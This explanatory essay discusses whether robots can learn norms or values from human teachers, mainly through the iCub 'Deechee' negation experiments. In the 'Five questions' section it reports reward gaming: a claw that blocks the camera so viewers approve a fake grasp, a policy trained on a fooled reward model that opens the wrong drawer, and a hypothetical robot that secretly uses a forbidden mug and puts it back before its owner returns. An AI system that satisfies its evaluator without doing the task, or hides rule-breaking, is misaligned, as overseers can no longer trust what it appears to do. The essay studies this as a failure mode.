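# Robots that learn norms and values from human teachers

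## What it would mean for a robot to learn a norm or a value

Some robots learn part of what to do from the people around them. A person forbids an object, praises a movement, frowns, pushes the robot's arm away or explains a house rule, and a learning program uses that reaction to change how the robot behaves later. Researchers have run such experiments since the early 2000s, some to build machines that people can train without writing code, others to test theories of how children learn. In each experiment, the robot may have acquired a norm or a value, or it may have learned something simpler that produces the same behaviour, such as no longer reaching for a forbidden object.

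Before such robots existed, Turing (1950), who helped found computer science, suggested that engineers program a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to program an adult's. A punishment signal would make whatever this "child machine" had just done less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make it more likely. He noted that these definitions did not assume the machine had feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also pointed out that a teacher who can only reward and punish can pass on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher could give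 orders. He expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, which is still the main difficulty in interpreting experiments in teaching robots.

### The people called caregivers

Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, described a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could take part in infant-like interactions with a human caregiver. Later researchers kept the vocabulary of parent and child, which mostly describes a role. In *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) recruited ten adults, most of them students or university employees, to teach a child-like humanoid called iCub the names of shapes on cardboard boxes. The researchers asked them to imagine the robot as a two-year-old. Each adult came for five sessions of about five minutes and received £20 at the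 end. An operator stayed in the room, usually with a helper who put dropped boxes back on the table.

A robot's contact with its teacher can be even briefer. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a humanoid robot called Pepper visited ten locations and asked up to three questions at each about what was permitted there. The experimenter answered using the results of earlier studies of norms, and three questions took about ten seconds. Even "long-term" studies in this field can involve little contact. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 such studies from two decades, and included only those in which the same users met the robot in more than three sessions across three consecutive days.

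The volunteers also come from a narrow range of backgrounds, as far as published studies show. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) covers 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction. Only 270 of them clearly reported participants' education, and in 239 of those the participants were highly educated. Of 272 recorded study locations, 203 were in Western countries.

"Teacher" is the more accurate word for nearly all these people. Researchers can learn from a few minutes of scolding whether a learning program responds to it, but not what effect years of living with the same family would have. If it takes years to hold a rule as one's own, the sessions are too short for that to begin.

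### Norms, values and rewards

A norm is a rule about what to do or not do in a given setting that members of a community mostly follow and demand of one another. This demand distinguishes a norm from a widespread preference. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) points out that many people put milk in their coffee but don't insist that others do the same, which makes it a preference.

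A value, such as fairness or freedom, is something an agent cares about for its own sake. It guides many different actions and does not depend on a reward each time. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, says that norms usually concern specific actions and situations, whereas values apply across them. People also rank their values and trade one off against another. Schwartz adds that values are inseparable from feeling. If feeling is essential, no experiment that records only behaviour could establish that a robot has a value. The robot studies can, however, provide evidence about the other parts of the definition, which have consequences an experimenter can look for.

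In machine learning, reward is a number that a learning rule uses to make some actions more likely and others less likely. The designers decide where it comes from, such as a button, a smile detector or a count of finished tasks. Textbooks in the field use the word "value" to mean the total reward a learner can expect from a given situation onward. A robot can have a value in this sense, which is a forecast of reward, without caring about anything.

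### One mug, four things a robot might have learned

Suppose a household robot clears the kitchen every evening but must not take one mug, which belonged to the owner's late father. After some weeks of teaching, the owner is satisfied, but the robot could have learned any of several things.

A robot that learns to say "no" may have learned a word without learning a norm. Suppose a robot has heard "no" whenever its hand came near a mug, and now says "no" when somebody holds the mug out. The program that Förster and colleagues used stored the most strongly stressed word of each utterance, together with a record of the robot's behaviour, the object in front of it and its internal state at that moment. The robot later spoke whichever word best matched its current state. The stored words affected only its speech, so a robot of that design could say "no" at the right moment while its hand closed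 around the mug.

A robot that has learned from being punished for reaching for a blue mug will keep its hand off the mug, and for many purposes that is enough. It is less certain what the robot has learned to avoid, which could be that mug, anything blue, the shelf, or reaching while the owner stands in the doorway. Kelly gives a human parallel in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, a philosopher's essay on why people follow rules. A driver who loves speed keeps to 55 miles an hour for fear of a ticket, and accelerates where she knows there are no police. But she still knows there is a limit, whereas a robot trained only by scolding may have nothing in its program that corresponds to a rule.

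A robot that represents the rule goes a step further. Its program would contain something like "do not take this mug unless the owner allows it", and it could report the rule, apply it to a case that nobody has ever punished, or detect that it conflicts with another instruction. But a robot can represent a rule without following it. Kelly mentions the basketball fan who knows the rule book by heart and never plays, and the scholar who knows every norm of ancient Sparta. Researchers also disagree about whether people need such sentence-like rules in their heads to follow norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) sets out several alternatives, including the proposal that people store norms implicitly, as a map of which actions bring rewards in which surroundings. So the lack of an explicit rule in a robot's memory is evidence against its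 having a norm, but not proof.

Finally, the robot might care about the keepsake the rule protects and, through it, about the owner. Then its behaviour should sometimes depart from the rule. If the mug were about to fall off the table, the robot would catch it, although the rule forbids handling it. It would also be careful with the father's old letters, which nobody has mentioned. Caring in this sense differs even from what psychologists call internalisation, in which a person who followed a rule because someone enforced it comes to follow it as her own. A person who has thoroughly internalised "never touch that mug" can let it fall rather than break the rule.

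### How the robots learn

Four methods recur in the experiments. One is associative learning, which links two things because they occur together. For example, a program that stores the sound "no" with whatever its sensors registered at that moment will connect the two from then on, without reasoning about why the person spoke.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives reward for some of them. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. A teacher's praise or scolding can supply the reward.

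In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches a person act and works backward to the reward that person seems to be pursuing. The robot can then pursue the same reward.

A robot can learn norms as explicit rules, which are statements rather than tendencies. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that keeps a database of rules about who may do what with owned objects. The robot can add a rule from a single instruction or generalise one from several examples.

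None of these methods directly teaches a robot to care about the mug. Malle and colleagues object that reinforcement learning and its inverse yield only behaviour that accords with what people do or punish. The learner can express only that a certain action scores best in a given situation, and the reason might be a norm, a desire, a habit or physical convenience. Inverse reinforcement learning has the further weakness that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For example, a family that never touches the mug may treasure it or may simply find it ugly. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), this ambiguity remains unless the program assumes something about how people turn their aims into actions.

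Explicit rules avoid that objection but face another. Something has to connect the stored sentence to the robot's arm, and in practice the designers make that connection. In Turing's sketch of a machine that obeys orders, the machine may learn which orders to obey, but its obedience is built in, because the builder makes the action follow automatically once the machine classes an order as "well established".

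### Five questions to put to each robot

The first thing to ask about any of these robots is whether it learned its preferences or its designers set them. In the Hertfordshire experiment, the iCub smiled and reached for some boxes, and frowned and turned its head away from others. The designers had set these preferences, which a visitor could easily have mistaken for the robot's own tastes, by assigning every box a valence, a positive, neutral or negative number. They reshuffled the numbers between sessions, so that over five sessions each box had a positive number twice, a negative one twice and a neutral one once. They had also decided in advance that resistance against the robot's arm would make its internal state negative. The robot had only vocabulary left to learn. Some built-in starting point is unavoidable, and presumably children have one too, but a designer who decides that frowns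 are bad leaves the robot much more to learn than one who decides that a particular mug is bad.

One test of whether a robot has learned a norm is whether its behaviour lasts when nobody watches or reacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning behind this test. If someone follows a norm only as a means to something else, they should stop complying once the reward, punishment or social expectation is gone. But researchers often switch off a robot's learning when training ends, which fixes its policy. Such a robot will leave the mug alone indefinitely, whether or not anyone is home, so passing the test would show little. A fair test leaves the learning running and withdraws the reactions. A single lapse is also weak evidence, because people override norms they sincerely hold. The encyclopedia's example is a diner who feels the pull of the rule about tipping and still leaves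 no tip.

New cases are informative only if the robot handles them correctly for the right reason, and a wrong reason can easily go unnoticed. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with a "reward model", a program that takes the teacher's role by scoring, from camera images, how well the robot is carrying out an instruction. In one task the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Before this training, the policy picked a cube by its position. The training raised the share of trials in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of the cubes, and removed the error in two others. Anyone who had seen only those two arrangements would have concluded that the robot knew which cube the instruction meant.

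It also matters what the robot does when it can win approval by breaking the rule or taking a shortcut. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, but a robot can sometimes satisfy the teacher without doing what the teacher wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case in which people watched a robotic claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot ended up placing the claw between the camera and the object, and the viewers approved, although the claw only appeared to be grasping the object.

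A reward model that takes the teacher's place can be fooled in a similar way. Luo and colleagues used one to train a robot to open the middle one of several drawers. In simulation, the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, which looks like learning, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9. On a physical arm, that error rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. When the robot was trained on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened, the error rate on the physical arm was 10.0%. Given one success and one failure, the reward model scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong drawer, that fell to about 54%, close to chance. Most failed attempts accomplish little and score badly, whereas opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. The equivalent in the kitchen would be a robot that uses the mug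 all day and puts it back on the shelf before the owner comes home.

The last question has two parts, which bear on different concepts. The first is whether the learner weighs the rule against other aims. If the owner is choking and the forbidden mug is the only cup within reach, a robot that cares about the owner should take it. A reward learner can make such a choice in a limited sense, by comparing the penalty for taking the mug with the reward for helping. Malle and colleagues object that without representing either norm, it cannot recognise that the two conflict or explain how it resolved the conflict. The second part is whether the learner expects others to follow the rule. People who adopt a norm tend to enforce it as well as obey it, so a robot that held the household's norm should object in some way when a guest reaches for the mug. This expectation is less essential to a value,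 since someone can care a great deal about an old mug without expecting guests to.

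## A robot that learned to say "no" to things it disliked

The iCub robot at the University of Hertfordshire is a good first case because its designers published its program, its settings and a count of the times it said "no". *Robots That Say "No"* (Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv, 2017) describes the experiment, and Förster's doctoral thesis, *Robots that Say 'No'* (2013), gives a far longer account. The researchers were studying how children learn to talk. "No" is usually among a child's first ten words, yet most robots that learn language learn nouns. Engineers can teach a robot the word "heart" by linking the sound to what its camera registers when a heart is in view, a process called symbol grounding. "No" is harder to teach because it doesn't name anything a camera could detect.

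The researchers turned to the speaker's feelings instead. Two of the three classic studies of early negation that Förster reviews found that children first use "no" to reject something, presumably because they don't want it. So the team gave the robot a crude stand-in for wanting and not wanting, and looked at whether it could get the word "no" from people's reactions to it. They called this the rejection experiment, to distinguish it from a companion experiment in which teachers also forbade some of the objects.

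The researchers called the robot Deechee, and the five boxes showed a triangle, a moon, a square, a heart and a circle. Four of the ten volunteers had children, and two had no experience with children at all. The experimenters told the volunteers that Deechee would like some boxes and dislike others, but did not mention that they were studying negation or explain how the robot learned. One volunteer formed his own theory and used as few different words as possible, hoping to speed up the learning. The researchers found out only because a colleague shared a house with him.

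### From a lifted box to a spoken word

Each exchange began when the teacher picked up a box. Deechee's software tracked the boxes and the teacher's face, and detected when a box left the table. It then looked up the box's valence in a list the experimenters had written and set the robot's motivation value, a number between −1 and +1, accordingly. The value stayed neutral as long as every box was on the table. The learning program simplified the value to negative, neutral or positive.

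The list was the same for all ten teachers. The heart, for instance, was positive in everyone's first session, then negative, neutral, positive and negative again. The experimenters reshuffled the numbers so that teachers could not tell in advance which boxes Deechee would "dislike" and would therefore keep offering it some of them. The reshuffling was also useful because "no" might have become just another name for the heart if the heart had been negative in every session.

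The motivation value determined whether Deechee smiled and reached or frowned and turned away. To reach, it held out a hand, palm up. Förster had considered making it grasp the box, but he had no reliable grasping software and the boxes were large. Teachers understood the open hand at once, and he suspected that politeness made the gesture hard to ignore. When Deechee disliked a box, it looked at it briefly and then turned away, as infants do when offered food they dislike. If the box was still in the middle of its view, it turned away again, and several turns in a row could look like a shake of the head. With a neutral box, it kept a blank face and looked back and forth between the box and the teacher.

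None of this depended on what the teacher said, because Deechee could not hear during a session. A headset recorded the teacher's speech, and the researchers processed the recording afterwards, which is why they left at least a day between sessions. Speech recognition was not yet good enough for the job, so they had the recordings transcribed by hand. Software then divided the speech into utterances, mainly at the pauses, and kept one word from each, the most strongly stressed. It scored every word with a simple product:

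stress = highest pitch × greatest energy × duration

The three quantities were first put on a common scale. The program might keep either "no" or "like" from "No, you don't like that", but it could keep only "no" when that was the whole utterance.

The program stored each word with a record of the robot's state, which had five entries: what the robot was doing, which box the teacher had lifted, whether a face was in view, the motivation value, and whether anything was pushing against the arm. Nobody pushed the arm in this experiment, so the last entry was always zero. These pairs of word and state made up the robot's lexicon. Each teacher started with an empty lexicon, so Deechee was silent in the first session and afterwards could say only words that teacher had already used.

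From the second session on, the program compared the robot's current state with the stored ones about 30 times a second. It used nearest-neighbour matching, finding the three most similar records and choosing the word they best supported. Saying a word after every comparison would have made the robot babble, so the program kept a running score for each word. The score rose when the word matched and fell when it didn't, and Deechee spoke the word when its score reached a threshold. The threshold was lowest for boxes with a positive number and highest for neutral ones. Once Deechee had said a word, the program held it back until the robot said a different word or its state changed.

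An invented example shows how "no" could carry over from one box to another. In the second session, the teacher lifts the heart, which is negative that day. Deechee turns away, and the teacher says "No?" The program stores "no" with the state "turning away, heart, face in view, negative". In the third session, the square is positive, and the teacher names it while Deechee reaches for it. In the fourth session, the square is negative, and Deechee's state is "turning away, square, face in view, negative". This state is closer to the record for "no" than to the one for "square", so Deechee may well say "no", even though the teacher has never said it about the square.

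### Speaking for the learner

For this to work, teachers have to say "no" while the robot's state is negative, and nobody had asked them to. The researchers relied on a habit that studies of child language had described decades earlier. When a small child pulls a face or pushes a plate away, adults tend to put the child's apparent feeling into words. The researchers call such a remark an intent interpretation, and a negative intent interpretation when the words are negative, as in "No, you don't like that". Because the child's expression prompts the remark, the child tends to hear the word while still in the state it describes. A learner therefore only has to link things that occur together, without following the teacher's gaze or working out which object she means.

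To find out how much the robot's expressions mattered, the team compared their recordings with those from an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues. That experiment used the same robot, the same room and very similar instructions, but the robot showed no likes or dislikes. Its nine teachers hardly ever used negation, and "no" was their fiftieth most frequent word. In the rejection experiment, "no" was among the ten most frequent words, and about one utterance in six or seven contained a negation word. The teachers produced 332% more negative utterances per minute than those in the earlier experiment, although they did not talk significantly more overall.

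The robot's frowns may not fully explain that rise. Only the later group had heard beforehand that the robot had likes and dislikes, and that alone may have led some of them to talk about what it didn't like. Förster and colleagues say they don't know whether this instruction changed how people spoke. The boxes seem to have differed too, since "blue", "red" and "green" were among the most common words in the earlier recordings and the later boxes were black and white. The baseline is also weak because one of the nine earlier teachers produced 54 of the group's 76 negative utterances, by the counts in the follow-up paper by Förster and colleagues.

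What the teachers said is better evidence than how often they said it. The researchers sorted the negative utterances by purpose, and three purposes were by far the most common.

| Kind of utterance | Example | Share of negative utterances | Times it contained "no" | Times the program kept that "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative intent interpretation | "No, you don't like the circle" | 31% | 97 | 62 |
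| Question about the robot's feelings | "You don't like the heart?" | 30% | 127 | 95 |
| Factual denial | "No, it's not a heart" | 22% | 137 | 44 |

(Factual denials were nearer 20% in the follow-up paper's counts, but the order is the same.) About 60% of the negation concerned what the robot seemed to feel or want, although one would expect mostly correction in a lesson about the names of shapes. The split between interpretations and questions is less certain, because they differ only in whether the speaker expects an answer, which is hard to judge from a bare "No?" The two people who classified the utterances confused these two kinds more than any others.

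Factual denials contained the most "no"s, but teachers seldom stressed the word in them. They stressed it much more often, or said it on its own, when they talked about Deechee's feelings. As a result, 157 of the 201 "no"s that reached the lexicon from these three kinds of utterance came from remarks about feelings. Some teachers responded to a frown with "why are you sad?" instead of a negative, and Deechee could pick up "sad" in the same way.

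Interpretations were timed better than questions. Deechee's state was negative during 66% of interpretations, neutral during 25% and positive during 9%, compared with 40%, 41% and 19% for questions. A program that learns only from co-occurrence gives a "no" from a badly timed question the same weight as any other. Förster and colleagues think this explains some of the occasions when Deechee said "no" for no apparent reason.

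### How often "no" made sense

A coder judged from the recordings, as any fluent speaker might, whether each negative word from the robot made sense at that point in the conversation. Of Deechee's 224 negative utterances, 148 (66%) made sense. The figure was 68% in the last two sessions, and the follow-up paper reports a success rate of 65 to 70%.

The results varied widely between teachers. Deechee's negative utterances fitted 92% of the time with one teacher and 45% with another. With three of the ten, it never used a negation word. Two of those three had said little that was negative, but the third had made 49 negative intent interpretations, a number only one other teacher equalled. Hearing "no" often was evidently not enough. The word also had to be the most stressed in its utterance and coincide with the right state, and even then Deechee could instead say a word it had stored more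 often under the same state.

The overall figure also makes the robot look slightly better than it was. It includes 27 cases in which the teacher said something like "you don't like it" and Deechee's "no" sounded like agreement, and the coder accepted 26 of them. Another 20 were negative commands, all from sessions with a single teacher, and the coder accepted most of those too. Refusals are closer to what the experiment was about. In these, the robot rejected a box in the teacher's hand or seemed to be answering a question such as "do you want it?" The coder accepted 90 of the 156 refusals, or 58%.

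The researchers could find no study that had counted how often a toddler's "no" fits, so the two-thirds figure can't be compared with children's. The best available comparison is the companion experiment, where the same learning program reached only about 30% in the final two sessions. The way the program works therefore does not by itself explain the two-thirds figure.

It is a soft figure all the same. The coder who judged all 224 utterances was Förster himself. A second coder judged a random sample of about a fifth of the robot's negative utterances from both experiments, and the two agreed about fit roughly 65% of the time. Researchers usually correct such percentages for luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

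κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.41 for fit and 0.46 for the type of negation the robot had produced (such as a refusal or a factual denial), compared with 0.74 for the type of the teachers' own negative utterances. On one widely used scale, values just above 0.4 count as moderate agreement, but on a stricter one, values below 0.67 are too low to support any conclusions. Förster does not seem to have been generous to his own robot. Excluding borderline words such as "go", he accepted 46 utterances in the shared sample and the second coder accepted 48, though they often accepted different ones.

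Timing caused much of the disagreement. In conversation people normally answer within about a second, and when a "no" comes later it is hard to tell what it answers. Deechee spoke whenever a word's score reached the threshold, whether or not anyone had just asked it something. Förster transcribes a moment from the final session with the teacher who had pared down his vocabulary. The teacher holds out the moon. Deechee starts to frown and, nearly two seconds later, says "crescent". The teacher praises it, quickly puts the box down and picks up the circle, just as Deechee says "no". He laughs and tells it to stop saying no.

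The experimenters' list marked the moon as negative that day and the circle as positive, so the "no" was probably a late reaction to the moon, spoken only after the program had set "crescent" aside. The teacher had no way of knowing this. To him, it could have been a refusal of the circle, a correction of "crescent", or a sign that Deechee was tired of the game. The coders, too, often could not tell whether a "no" was a move within the naming game or a refusal to play it. Förster used a computer to search for categories whose merger would improve agreement, and the results pointed to combining refusals with factual denials. He rejected this because researchers who study children treat the two as clearly distinct.

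Förster points out that people have similar trouble with young children, and that deaf children are the fairest comparison for a robot that can't hear. In a 1999 study he cites, coders agreed on the purpose of 18-month-old deaf children's communication only slightly more than half the time. His own coders agreed on the type of Deechee's negative utterances 56% of the time.

### What Deechee learned and what it was given

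Deechee learned when to say "no", which is a real achievement. Nobody programmed the word into it, and its teachers did not know they were supposed to teach it. Deechee still used it appropriately more often than not, with boxes whose numbers kept changing.

Deechee did not learn what to like or dislike, because the experimenters set its preferences in a list that teachers could not change by talking. A teacher who spent all five sessions praising the heart would still have seen Deechee turn away from it in the second and the fifth. The frown, the turn of the head and the outstretched hand were also in place before teaching began. The dislikes affected only the robot's expression, its movements and how readily it spoke, and the experimenters could reverse them overnight without changing anything else in the program. A value in the full sense would be harder to replace. Enactivists, who think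 that things can matter only to a being that has to keep itself going, would say that nothing mattered to Deechee at all.

The researchers describe their program as the first to ground words in emotion as well as in what a robot senses and does. The experiment supports this claim less clearly than it supports their account of the teachers. Deechee turned away from a box exactly when its motivation value was negative and reached for one exactly when it was positive. The stored record contained both the movement and the value, so the two nearly always gave the program the same information. If the designers had deleted the motivation value from the record, Deechee would probably have learned "no" about as well, as a word that goes with turning away. The motivation system was still needed to produce the frowns that got people to say "no".

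Using a word appropriately was also weak evidence that the robot had the ability the word normally requires. The coder classed 19 of Deechee's utterances as factual denials, the kind of "no" that answers a false statement, and judged 12 of them appropriate. Yet the program could neither hear the statements nor check whether they were true. Roy Pea, whose work on children's negation informed the research, had thought that such denials require abstract mental representations. Förster concluded that this requirement might be too strict. One could equally conclude that observers credit a speaker with abilities it lacks, and this seems the safer reading for a robot whose inner workings are documented.

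Deechee said "no" when it refused things, but it never found out whether the word achieved anything. A toddler who says "no" to a spoonful of spinach may see the spoon withdrawn, and can learn that the word is a way to make things stop. Deechee could not learn this, because its program did not register a success when the teacher took the moon away after a "no", or a failure when he kept holding it out. Förster and colleagues suggest adding reinforcement learning, with rewards based on signals from the teacher or on the robot's own successful use of words.

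## What happened when the robot's teachers forbade objects

In the rejection experiment, the teachers never had to stop Deechee from doing anything. Parents have to stop small children constantly, and the psychoanalyst René Spitz thought that children learn to say "no" from this. In his 1957 account, a child reaches for something, a parent says "no", and the child doesn't get to finish. This frustrates the child, who comes to associate the frustration with the word. Later the child puts itself in the parent's place and uses the word to refuse things.

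Förster and colleagues tested this idea in a companion study, the prohibition experiment, published in 2019. They expected Deechee to do better, because people who forbid things say "no" a lot and the robot would have more examples to learn from. But its "no" made sense less than half as often as before.

The experiment covered only part of Spitz's account, because Deechee's program had no concept of itself or of anyone else and so could not put itself in the teacher's place. The researchers were testing whether forbidding exposes a learner to "no" while it is in a negative state. Spitz's account, as Roy Pea later summarised it, also had a gap that turned out to matter. It left open whether the parent's hand, the word itself or something else interrupts the child.

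### A push on the arm

Ten new volunteers taught Deechee the names of the boxes. The learning program and the list of likes and dislikes were the same as before, but in the first three sessions, two or three of the five boxes had coloured dots on the side facing the teacher. The experimenters told the teachers that Deechee was not allowed to touch these boxes, and to push its arm away if it tried. The experimenters demonstrated the push beforehand, on the wrist or forearm, to protect the robot's hand and to help people get over any fear of touching it.

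A push made Deechee's motivation value negative at once. The robot frowned and looked at the teacher's face for longer than usual, but it did not turn away, because the designers had switched off that response for this situation. Deechee could now be in a negative state either because the teacher had shown it a box it disliked or because the teacher had pushed it away from a box it liked. It reached only for boxes it liked, so the teacher rarely needed to stop it from touching a forbidden box that it disliked. The experimenters placed the dots so that every session included at least one box that Deechee liked and was not allowed to touch.

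In the last two sessions there were no dots and nobody had to push. The setup was the same as in the rejection experiment, and the researchers used these sessions to compare what the robot had learned in the two experiments.

### More examples of "no", and worse use of it

The teachers used many negative words when they forbade things. They produced 391% more negative utterances per minute than the teachers in the earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues. This was a larger rise than in the rejection experiment, but it was measured against the same weak baseline. A comparison within the group is more convincing. The teachers averaged about 4.5 negative utterances a minute in the third session and 2.3 in the fourth, when the dots had gone, according to the supplementary tables that Förster and colleagues released with a 2018 version of the paper.

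Of the 946 negative utterances, 200 (21%) were prohibitions, such as "No, you can't touch that". This was the largest category, although teachers had reason to forbid things in only three of the five sessions. Each of the ten teachers produced between 7 and 39 prohibitions. Another 65 utterances were "disallowances", which state a general restriction and need not respond to anything the robot is doing, such as "You can't have this one", said while taking something off a shelf. Remarks and questions about Deechee's feelings made up a smaller share than in the rejection experiment, probably because forbidding took up some of the time.

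Prohibitions were also a good source of negative words for the learning program. Every prohibition contained a negative word, and in about 60% of them it was the stressed word that the program kept, compared with 38% of remarks such as "you don't like it". The program kept "no" 272 times in this experiment, and 85 of those came from prohibitions, more than from any other kind of utterance.

Yet in the last two sessions, the coder judged that only 41 (30%) of Deechee's 136 negative utterances made sense. The researchers also calculated the percentage for each teacher and averaged those figures, so that robots that produced more negative utterances would not dominate the result. The average was 33%, compared with 74% in the rejection experiment. When the researchers left out teachers whose robots had produced fewer than ten negative utterances, the averages were 28% and 64%. Both differences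 were statistically significant, although the second comparison included only eleven of the twenty teachers.

The supplementary tables also show when the trouble started. They give totals for all sessions and for the last two, and subtracting one from the other leaves sessions 2 and 3. (Deechee was silent in session 1.)

| Negative utterances that made sense | Sessions 2 and 3 | Sessions 4 and 5 |
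|---|---|---|
| Rejection experiment | 91 of 140 (65%) | 57 of 84 (68%) |
| Prohibition experiment | 100 of 146 (68%) | 41 of 136 (30%) |

While some boxes were forbidden, Deechee did as well as it had in the rejection experiment. Its success rate collapsed when the ban ended.

Part of the reason must be that a ban makes many uses of "no" sound sensible. The robot's "no" can pass as agreement when a teacher has just said "no, you can't have that", or as a reminder to itself when it is reaching for a forbidden box. These two kinds account for 49 of the 100 utterances that made sense in sessions 2 and 3, and 9 of the 41 in the last two sessions. But the coder also accepted a smaller share of Deechee's refusals, 63% in sessions 2 and 3 and 35% afterwards, so the change of setting may not be the whole explanation. By session 4, Deechee's lexicon also held words from three sessions of forbidding.

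Judgements about single utterances are not very reliable. According to the 2019 article, a single check of agreement between the two coders across both experiments gave a kappa of 0.46 for whether an utterance fitted and 0.41 for its type. Förster's thesis has the two figures the other way round, but agreement was barely moderate in either case. Weak agreement is unlikely to have produced a gap of nearly 40 percentage points, since random disagreement tends to shrink a difference. The researchers had also predicted an improvement, so any bias towards their prediction would have worked against the result they got.

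### What Deechee was doing when the teacher said "no"

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers lined up each session's recordings of the teacher's speech, the pressure on the robot's arm, and the robot's motivation value. They treated a remark and a push as connected if they were no more than four seconds apart. They counted prohibitions and disallowances together.

The researchers had expected teachers to push the robot's arm and say "no" at the same time, but teachers did this in only 18% of cases. In 46% the teacher did not push at all, and in 12% the teacher spoke first and pushed afterwards. Many teachers held the forbidden box out of the robot's reach instead.

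The supplementary table accounts for the remaining quarter, but it contains an error. It lists 312 remarks, whereas the researchers counted 265 prohibitions and disallowances. The two counts agree for seven of the teachers. For the other three, the entries for remarks without a push exceed the total number of such remarks those teachers made. The right-hand column below leaves out the 47 surplus entries.

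| When the teacher spoke | As published | Without the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| With no push | 46% | 36% |
| Before a push | 12% | 14% |
| During a push | 18% | 21% |
| Starting before a push and running into it | 11% | 13% |
| Between two pushes | 5% | 6% |
| After a push | 4% | 5% |
| Starting during a push and outlasting it | 3% | 4% |
| Across several pushes | 1% | 2% |

The correction makes the teachers look somewhat more obedient, but half of the remarks still came before any push or without one.

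The timing mattered because the program stored each word with the robot's state at that moment. For example, if Deechee likes a forbidden square, it smiles and reaches for it, and the teacher lifts the box away and says "no". The program stores "no" with the state "reaching, square, face in view, positive, no pressure on the arm". Two sessions later, nothing is forbidden, and Deechee again reaches for a square it likes. Its state now matches the stored one exactly, so it may smile, hold out its hand and say "no".

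If a teacher was still speaking when a push began, the program made two records of the remark, one positive and one negative, because it started a new record whenever Deechee's state changed. In his thesis, Förster averaged the states across teachers and found that Deechee was in a positive state during about half of the prohibitions and disallowances, and in a negative one during about 40%. Remarks about Deechee's feelings matched its state more closely, as in the rejection experiment, because teachers made them in response to a frown, but prohibited an object when Deechee reached for it eagerly.

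Förster and colleagues regard bad timing as the main cause of the failure, but their figures for individual teachers fit this explanation less well than the averages do. One teacher pushed on nearly every occasion, and while that person was forbidding things, Deechee's state was recorded as negative 29 times and positive 8 times. In the last two sessions, only 10 of the robot's 37 negative utterances with this teacher made sense. Another teacher did not push at all in the second and third sessions, and 23 records were positive and 10 negative. With that teacher, 11 of the robot's 18 negative utterances made sense. The timing explanation predicts the opposite pattern, though two teachers are too few to settle the matter, especially as Deechee also learned from everything else they said.

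Good timing may not have helped much because of how the program recorded states. During a push, the motivation value was negative while the robot was reaching, whereas in the rejection experiment a negative value had accompanied turning away. A perfectly timed "no" would therefore go into the lexicon with "reaching, square, face in view, negative, pressure on the arm". In session 4, Deechee's state differs from that record in two entries both when it turns away from a square it dislikes (movement and pressure) and when it reaches for one it likes (motivation value and pressure). Unless the program gave extra weight to the motivation value, such a record would favour "no" about equally in both situations. A badly timed "no" exactly matched the wrong situation, in which Deechee reaches for a square it likes.

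### How a child might manage it

Toddlers seem to respond to prohibitions even when nobody enforces them physically. Förster and colleagues searched YouTube for home videos of parents forbidding things, and in some of them words alone stopped and upset the child. In others, the parent spoke and then held the child back. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal and offer three explanations of how words alone could come to frustrate a child.

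A child might learn from being held back. If a parent has often restrained the child while saying "no", the child finds out that resistance is useless, and eventually the word alone is enough to stop it. Alternatively, the child might infer that resistance is useless without ever having been restrained, because it can tell from the parent's voice that the parent objects and knows from daily life that parents usually get their way. Finally, the child might catch the parent's mood, so that a sharp "no" makes it feel bad without any reasoning about what will happen next.

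Förster and colleagues think a purely associative learner could manage only one of these explanations, catching a mood, because the word and the bad feeling would then occur together. The others require a learner that tracks whether its actions achieve its goals. Reinforcement learning does this, and the researchers suggest it could replace or supplement the program they used.

Förster and colleagues' argument assumes that children get "no" mainly from prohibitions and that the volunteers forbade things much as parents do. Someone who doubts the first assumption could conclude instead that children do learn the word by association, and that Spitz was wrong about where they hear it. The obvious alternative source is remarks about a child's feelings, which gave Deechee a usable "no" in the rejection experiment. Förster and colleagues accept that their results rule out neither source. The second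 assumption is uncertain because the experiment can't show why the volunteers avoided pushing. They may have felt awkward about touching a robot, or people in general may prefer gentler ways of stopping a child.

The case against association is also limited, because associative learning does not always require two things to happen at once. Pavlov's dogs learned to connect a signal with food that came after it. A program that linked each word to the robot's state over the next few seconds would have caught the cases in which a teacher said "no" and then pushed.

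It would still have missed the cases with no push, because in those cases Deechee had nothing to be frustrated about. The robot had no goal of touching the box, so it stayed content when the teacher moved the box away. The researchers know from their own children that toddlers react differently. They propose that the robot should become frustrated whenever another agent keeps it from reaching an object for too long. That would change the motivation system, while the old learning program could go on storing words as before. The experiment therefore makes a stronger case for giving the robot goals than for any particular way of learning words.

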